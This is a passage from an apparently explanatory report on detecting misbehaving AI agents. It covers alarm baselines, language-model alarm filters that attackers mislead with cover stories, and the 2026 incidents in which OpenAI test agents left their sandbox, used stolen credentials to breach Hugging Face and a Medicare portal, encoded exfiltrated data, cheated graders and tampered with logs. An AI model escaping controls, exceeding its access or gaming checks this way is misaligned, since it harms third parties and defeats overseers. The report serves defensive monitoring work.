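| Attacks that leave traces in | Attacks | Found without links | Found with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer | 238 | 63% | 66% |
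| two or more layers | 121 | 62% | 81% |

The links reveal about 23 more attacks of the second kind and about 7 more of the first. Since the attacks and signals are identical, this is the study's best evidence for joining records across systems. The links also create more work for analysts, because one attack can raise alarms on several linked identities. In the full system that Canale recommends, analysts open an average of 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 when each identity has a separate score.

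### Bulk reads that appear in one log

Links cannot help when the only evidence is an unusual volume in a single log. This was true of three types of attack. Two read whole tables from databases, and the third copied far more data than usual between sites. No detector that worked within the budget found any of the 39 cases.

Canale then added new baselines. For table reads, the program records how many rows each identity reads from each table in each hour. For copies between sites, it records volume by type of traffic. Each value $x$ receives a score for how far its logarithm lies from the usual mean $\mu$, in standard deviations $\sigma$:

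$$z=\frac{\ln x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An invented example shows why judging a table read may require both the identity and the data. The email agent usually reads 2,000 rows an hour from the contacts table and 10 from the customer history. A backup service reads a million rows of the customer history every hour. One hour, the agent reads 1,000 rows of the customer history as well as its usual contacts. The scores below use $\sigma=0.5$ for every baseline.

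| Baseline | Usual rows | Rows this hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent, all tables | 2,010 | 3,000 | 0.8 |
| the customer history, all readers | 1,000,010 | 1,001,000 | 0.002 |
| the agent's reads of the customer history | 10 | 1,000 | 9.2 |

The agent's total hardly changes because the agent always reads many contacts, and the table's total hardly changes because the backup is so large. A hundredfold increase appears only when the two records are joined.

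The new baselines found 29 of the 39 attacks inside the recommended system. The share of all attacks found rose from 71% to 80%. False alarms fell from 18.6 a day to 17.4, because some alarms that had been false now contained evidence of an attack. Canale also tested a version that ignored the hour of the day.

| Attack | Cases | Found before | Found with hourly baselines | Found when ignoring the hour |
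|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole-table reads | 25 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| copies between sites | 14 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Accounting for the hour helped with copies between sites because nightly backups make large transfers normal at two in the morning and odd at noon. It didn't change the number of table reads found, probably because the program needs five earlier values for the same hour before it uses them, and a 36-hour run doesn't contain that many. When an identity has too little history with a table, the program uses that identity's other tables, then the table's other readers. This fallback could also help with short-lived agents.

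Canale designed the baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped, so the results show that this gap could be closed, but the next one may be harder to close. The harmless look-alike in this experiment was the nightly backup, but other legitimate tasks also read the whole table. If a user asks an agent for a yearly report on every customer, these baselines will flag it.

### How much each record contributes

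Canale did not test a baseline per identity alone or per table alone, so the 22 table reads don't prove that both parts were necessary. Two other experiments come closer to separating what each record contributes. In one, Canale kept only the links between identities, removing those to data and network addresses. An early, untuned version then found 16% of attacks within the budget instead of 19%, a difference small enough to be noise by the study's own standard.

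In the other, Canale removed one layer of logs at a time. Removing either the identity logs or the data-storage logs lowered the share of attacks that the combined detectors found by 3 to 8 percentage points. Removing the logs of running programs lowered it from 72% to 28%. That larger drop is partly a result of the choice of attacks, since eight of the 26 types leave traces only in those logs.

The similar losses don't show that identity and data are equally useful, because the detector never had to work without identity. After Canale removed the sign-in and credential logs, the remaining entries still named the person or service that acted. Canale also didn't compare an identity-only monitor with a data-only monitor on the same agent runs. Cao and colleagues' benchmark runs would suit that comparison, but an analyst would first have to add delegation records and labels.

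### Missing identity keys

Joining records depends on knowing which entries belong to the same identity. Canale tested this by hiding the table of device owners. The combined detector's false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day, because a person and their device now counted as two identities, each with half the evidence and each able to trigger alarms. The share of attacks found within the budget fell only from 52% to 51%.

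Canale also deleted identifiers from log entries at random. When each identifier was missing from 30% of entries, false alarms rose from 318 to 512 a day for the baselines and from 31 to 38 for the combined detector, which found as many attacks as before. The missing identifiers added false alarms but did not stop the monitor from working, which counts against the study's description of identity tables as a single point of failure.

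Agents that share an account have the opposite problem, because they appear as one identity. This blurs the baseline and could let harmless signals from different agents add up to an alarm. Canale's experiments only split identities, so they don't show how much harm merging does.

### A language model as the last filter

A language model can read the remaining alarms and dismiss those that look harmless. In Canale's test, the model received each alarm with up to 25 log entries and facts about the identity, such as its role and usual hours. The combined detector had found 39 of 73 attacks at 32.7 false alarms a day.

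| Filter | False alarms a day | Attacks lost, of the 39 found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |

The models removed about 90% of false alarms, but also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks the detector had found. Canale tested whether an attacker could mislead them by trying different text in fields it could legitimately write, such as a program's name or a stated reason for access. Direct orders to ignore the alarm rarely worked. Plausible stories worked better, such as a program name saying that the on-call engineers had authorised a debugging session. On the first try, Flash-lite dismissed 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have kept, rising to 56% within eight tries. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% on the first try and no more after three further tries. A judge that checks an agent against its purpose could be misled in the same way.

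Canale also trained a small model to sort alarms, and its reward shows how a wish for fewer false alarms can lead to missed attacks. The model earned 1 point for dismissing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to review. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for dismissing it and earned 0.5 for sending it to review. If the chance of an attack is $p$, dismissing the alarm has the higher expected reward when

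$$(1-p)-p>0.5p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p<0.4$$

So this reward favours dismissing an alarm with a 39% chance of being real. After training, the model dismissed 43% to 86% of alarms about attack types it had not seen, up from 36%. Canale considers the reward a possible but unproven cause, because a fivefold penalty for dismissing attacks had mixed results.

The recommended system instead limits which alarms the model can dismiss. Alarms with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst, as do certain rare and severe signals. The model may dismiss other alarms only if it states at least 90% confidence. Over three two-day simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached an analyst regardless of the model's decisions. With Gemini 4 as the model, the other 25 also reached an analyst, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, Gemini 4's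 dismissals kept four attacks from reaching an analyst.

Links between identities also made the system harder to fool. An attacker used cover stories to try to hide seven attacks and hid none of them. Gemini 4 dismissed two of the targeted alarms, but each attack had also raised an alarm on a linked identity that the attacker couldn't influence.

### New attacks, larger companies and real logs

All of these results come from one author, who also wrote the design that the study tests. The simulated company has every log and every identifier unless an experiment removes them, and Canale describes the positive results as best cases. Most of the attacks, such as reading whole tables or signing in from two continents, are also easier to notice than unprompted drift, where an agent might open a few profiles to improve an email.

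Detection fell most on unfamiliar attacks. Canale tuned the rules on 16 attack types and wrote the other ten afterwards. The best detector found 97% of the first group and 30% of the second. Three of the ten later types were the bulk reads and copies that it could not detect at all. If all types were equally common, leaving those three out would raise the 30% to about 43%, still less than half the result on familiar attacks.

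Company size also matters. One of the combined detectors found 62% of attacks within the budget in a company of 200 people, but 32% in a company of 2,000 with ten times as much traffic. Canale kept the budget at ten false alarms for both, although the larger company would probably employ more analysts.

The results on outside data are weaker still:

- **CERT**, a simulated set of insider attacks from another research group, has 70 cases. Within ten false alarms a day, plain baselines found 53%, compared with 47% for the version with links and 30% for the version that discounts common signals. This reverses the order in Canale's own simulation, though 53% and 47% differ by only four cases.
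- **LANL**, a real collection of 1.05 billion sign-in records, contains 169 cases in which testers played the attacker. Baselines found 37% of them, but at 32,000 false alarms a day. The only detection within the budget was a single alarm that covered 19 cases, and it required an extra signal from a neural network.
- **DARPA's Transparent Computing data** records which programs on a real machine read, wrote and started what. The version with links found all three labelled attacks within minutes, at 109 false alarms a day. No detector found any of them within ten.

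LANL has only one kind of log and no table of identities, so there was little to join. Many companies' records of their agents are probably more like LANL than like Canale's simulation. Those companies would need to add delegation numbers and data-access logs before they could expect gains similar to the simulation's.

### ProvAgent: behaviour that fits another identity

In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) present a detector for records like DARPA's. They argue that earlier systems raise too many false alarms by defining identity too broadly. Such systems may treat all running programs as the same type, although `cat`, which displays files, and `nginx`, which serves web pages, normally do very different work. ProvAgent instead identifies a program by its name, a file by its path and a network connection by details such as its port.

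It first builds a graph of which programs touched which files and connections. A neural network turns the behaviour of each item in the graph into a list of numbers, and training pulls the lists of items with the same identity together and pushes others apart. For an item $i$, another item $p$ with the same identity and a set $N$ of items with different ones, the training minimises

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\phi_{ip}}}{e^{\phi_{ip}}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{\phi_{in}}}$$

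where $\phi$ is higher for more similar lists. If $\phi$ is 1.8 for the matching item and 0.2 for a single non-matching one, the loss is about 0.18. If the two values are swapped, it is about 1.78, so the network has a strong incentive to correct the mistake.

ProvAgent is trained on harmless activity and raises an alarm when something behaves like a different identity. The alarm shows which identity the behaviour resembles, which gives an analyst more information than a score alone. For example, if the email agent began to behave like the payroll agent, the alarm could name the payroll agent. A group of language-model agents then checks for false alarms and searches for steps the detector missed.

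Yan and colleagues report that the detector beats six existing systems on three public datasets, and that the investigation costs as little as $0.06 a day. On one of those datasets, the DARPA collection, Canale's detectors found nothing within the daily alarm limit. The two results can't be compared directly, because Canale counts alarms per identity against that limit and specialised detectors use other measures. Still, ProvAgent's results support the idea that a record of who acted is more useful when it includes what that identity normally does with particular files and connections.

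An identity based on program names would be too broad for many AI agents. If the email and payroll agents both run as `python`, they would share a profile. The email agent also searches mailboxes through a remote service, so the computer's own records might show the same connection whether the agent opened its user's mailbox or the manager's. A similar detector for agents would have to use the delegation record as the identity and the tool call's target as the data.

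### Deciding what is normal

Many security teams don't yet have a baseline of normal behaviour for their agents. Abnormal AI reports that 46% of security professionals in its 2026 survey considered their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing one. The survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Abnormal AI sells software that detects unusual behaviour, so it benefits from such a finding. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves oddly few in between. Respondents may have had different ideas of what a baseline for an agent is.

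The most often named obstacles to wider use of baselines were false alarms and the difficulty of defining normal activity. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, recommends that companies list their agents and give each one an owner who decides what is normal for it. If the owner writes this down, the monitor has a statement of purpose to use alongside the baseline.

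## What the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents of 2026 show

In the tests described so far, researchers usually knew which runs had gone wrong because they had planted the attacks or shortcuts themselves. In July 2026, two companies had to use their logs to work out what had gone wrong. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had found an intruder in its systems but didn't know who it was, and OpenAI didn't know where its agents had gone after they left their assigned task.

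The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. Their purpose was to break into an assigned target inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents looked for other ways to pass and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed and stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems.

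Neither company reports an outside attacker. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and messages from other agents. Such messages make it harder to distinguish an agent's own initiative from prompt injection. An agent that left its task after reading one resembles an agent that obeys a hidden command, except that the message came from another agent trying to finish a task.

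### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's sandboxed agents got software packages from an internal service. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other there, at first to ask for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared results and, later, credentials. OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something wrong four times.

| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
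|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | no response mentioned in its report |
| 27 June | agents scanning the internal network | linked the scan to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | signs that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | unusual identity-related calls connected with the package service | stopped the evaluation |

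The first three warnings came before the intrusion. On 27 June, the responders traced the alarm to the right evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe computers, so a scan looks like part of its job. This scan was wrong because it went beyond the assigned target. A rule ending any run that probed beyond its target would have left the responders less to decide.

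The response on 5 July dealt mainly with the software. OpenAI closed the flaw, reported it to the developer and stopped giving new runs a shared credential for the service. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

In the tests described in earlier sections, a drifting run counts as caught once the monitor flags it. By that measure, OpenAI's monitoring succeeded two weeks before the intrusion, and the failure came afterwards, when people had to interpret the alert.

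The alarm that finally stopped the evaluation concerned attacks by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Identity-based monitoring succeeded here, but it flagged the package service's identity rather than an agent's, and investigators still had to trace the activity back to ExploitGym. The agents had long shared one credential for the package service, so investigators could not have told them apart from a log of its use alone.

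Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. A monitor is less trustworthy once the agents it watches have its credentials, so OpenAI was fortunate that the alarm came before the agents read them.

OpenAI later ran its review system, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions, on a set of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false alarm rate. Better detection would also have achieved little if responders had treated the new alarms like the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. This addresses the actual failure, which was in how staff responded, but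 each false alarm they can't resolve in time now interrupts research.

### What alerted Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company found the intrusion by correlating several signals, and no single alert exposed it.

Accounts differ on how well this worked. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of the later reconstruction, says several security tools produced signals, but nothing joined them or raised their severity during the attack. *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a newsletter article by Tech Trenches, says the system joined the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The second account fits Hugging Face's disclosure better, because the company credits the correlation with finding the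 intrusion and includes paging a responder within minutes "any day of the week" in its list of repairs.

The agents entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut their access on the Monday. According to OpenAI, they went from a single process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The alarm apparently reached people too late to prevent most of the intrusion.

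### Reconstructing 17,000 events

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face then gave a log of more than 17,000 events to its own analysis agents, which did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company.

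A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of this detail came from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a sandbox on another company's infrastructure and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there while stopping the intrusion and matched them with its platform logs.

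The daily counts in noze's summary show how much this added. The agents took 3,779 of the recovered actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, before they reached Hugging Face's production systems. Together these make up 28% of the total:

$$\frac{3779+1135}{17613}\approx0.28$$

A company with only its own production logs would have missed this part of what happened, and few victims can expect to recover an intruder's records.

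The logs were also hard to read, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. A monitor that searches outgoing text for known secrets would have had the same limitation. A cautious label would survive the encoding, but only while the data stays in systems that carry the label. In one case, the agents downloaded a private benchmark archive, encrypted it outside Hugging Face and uploaded it to a public Hugging Face dataset. The returning archive would have looked like a new file from a user.

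### How the companies learned whose agents they were

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it or who ran it. The agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes. They entered with access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, then used stolen service credentials. They also obtained keys that let them issue valid credentials themselves. The subject column of a log would therefore have listed users, services and machines instead of the agents.

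Delegation records would have helped only if Hugging Face had refused requests that lacked them, since agents using someone else's token had no reason to identify themselves. noze argues that the intrusion depended more on identities than on flaws in code, partly because a shared account had administrator rights by mistake. That is a good reason to limit what each account can do, but it doesn't show that a monitor following those accounts would have found the agents behind them.

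On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet understood OpenAI's connection to the breach. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still describes an unidentified agent framework.

OpenAI discovered the link that day while investigating its own alarm. Its agents had kept files in an account at an outside storage service. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the address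 of OpenAI's package service.

The stolen credentials misled anyone who read them as a record of who was acting, but they became useful when investigators treated them as data. A credential is an exact string, so two companies can check whether they have found the same one without interpreting it. The storage account and the address then linked that string to OpenAI. Neither company seems to have had enough evidence to make the match alone, though OpenAI doesn't report when Hugging Face first noticed OpenAI's address in its records.

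### What the agents were after

The data the agents accessed gave investigators a clue to their aim. The only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

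This is an interpretation, and Hugging Face has become more careful about part of it. Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July the company replaced its statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections to the benchmarks. Dubach also warns against taking five datasets as the full extent of the intrusion. The agents also reached an internal database, credentials and private source code. They could have used all of these to get to the solutions, but an ordinary thief would take the same things.

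OpenAI's records support the cheating interpretation more directly. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx47$$

Most of the agents that turned to the board were stuck. Hard tasks also kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so the figure doesn't show that difficulty alone led them to use it.

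OpenAI also reviewed the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. It concluded that the agents were looking for solutions online and that some tried to hide this from the automatic grader. This text is probably better evidence than explanations given afterwards, like the Replit agent's, but it may still leave out what determined the action.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, which evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. If they could already cheat, they had less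 need for the solutions. They may have wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and benchmark files would also help with that.

The list of datasets can't show which of these was the aim, but it makes a connection with the benchmarks likely, which the borrowed credentials could not do. But the list would have looked the same if a person had broken in to steal benchmark solutions.

### The Medicare portal

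Three weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without anyone noticing. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

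This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered | 11 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
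| Owner of the system learned of it | by 13 July, from its own alerts | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | by 12 August |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched billions of old training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour, and by 12 August it had found the Medicare case through this search rather than through an alarm. The log of the agent's actions had existed since June, but apparently nobody had examined it for such behaviour. If the agents at Hugging Face had stayed in their sandbox, the Medicare case might still be unknown.

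A search of this size cannot replace a monitor that works during the run. Suppose OpenAI reviewed two billion runs and wrongly flagged one in a million. Its analysts would have had 2,000 false alarms to examine, and it would have been too late to stop any of the real intrusions.

The portal's identity records would have contained little about the agent, because it got in without an account or password. Labels on the data could have separated the public statistics from the internal files, but only if the portal had checked them when the agent read the files. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with the request it was given might have approved the intrusion, since the files could have helped with research on medical spending. The agent needed a written limit, such as a rule against bypassing a website's access controls.

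Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent before it found a way around the blocks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's network controls also blocked an agent that later got out by another route, and Hugging Face's controls denied 84 attempts to reach stored credentials and keys, according to Dubach. A monitor could look for refusals followed by success at the same target without needing a long baseline or labelled data. But agents also run into locked pages and expired links during ordinary work, and neither incident shows how many false alarms this rule would produce.

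OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the government. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its systems failed to detect the breach.

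### Evidence in several hands

Nobody had a full record of the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. The important parts were in four places.

| Evidence | Where it was | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| the agents' runs, reasoning and messages | OpenAI | their tasks and plans |
| platform logs | Hugging Face | which systems and datasets they reached |
| the agents' logs in the outside sandbox | another company's infrastructure, until Hugging Face retrieved them | the commands they ran from there |
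| files in the storage account | an outside storage service, until OpenAI preserved them | the credentials that linked the two investigations |

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had the best evidence of purpose and Hugging Face had the best evidence of harm, whereas most proposals for joining identity and data records assume that one company has both kinds of record. Dubach recommends that the company running an agent record the agent's actions, tool calls, identity events and network events on one clock, and have a tested way to contact anyone the agent affects. The second recommendation would have helped in the Australian Medicare incident, where the warning sat in a public inbox.

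The division also affects how far outsiders can trust the accounts. OpenAI has an interest in describing its agents' behaviour as rare, and Hugging Face has an interest in describing its response as quick. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asks OpenAI in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* to release the details for others to study. Wijk and colleagues spent a combined six days at OpenAI's offices. They report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their report covers the agents' behaviour, so it is not an independent check of Hugging Face's systems. In the Medicare case, Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. Victims can do this only if they keep good logs and somebody tells them where to look.

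### What two known cases can establish

The two incidents show that agents can depart from their purpose without an outside attacker, and that a well-funded developer can miss this for weeks even when it has the relevant records. They don't show how often this happens, because both involved internal agents at one developer, OpenAI, without the safeguards of its public products. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. OpenAI is therefore not the only developer with the problem, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of runs and the number of incidents that nobody noticed.

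Known cases are also a poor guide to which record a monitor should follow. An agent that reads a manager's mailbox with valid access is much less likely to end up in an incident report than one that breaks into another company. Suppose agents depart from their purpose 100 times, 50 with stolen credentials and 50 with their own. If companies discover 40% of the first kind and 4% of the second, they will know of 20 cases with stolen credentials and 2 without. Stolen credentials would then appear in 91% of known cases but only half of all cases.

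METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access could help determine what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do. To estimate how many departures go unnoticed, investigators would also have to examine a random sample of runs that raised no alarm.
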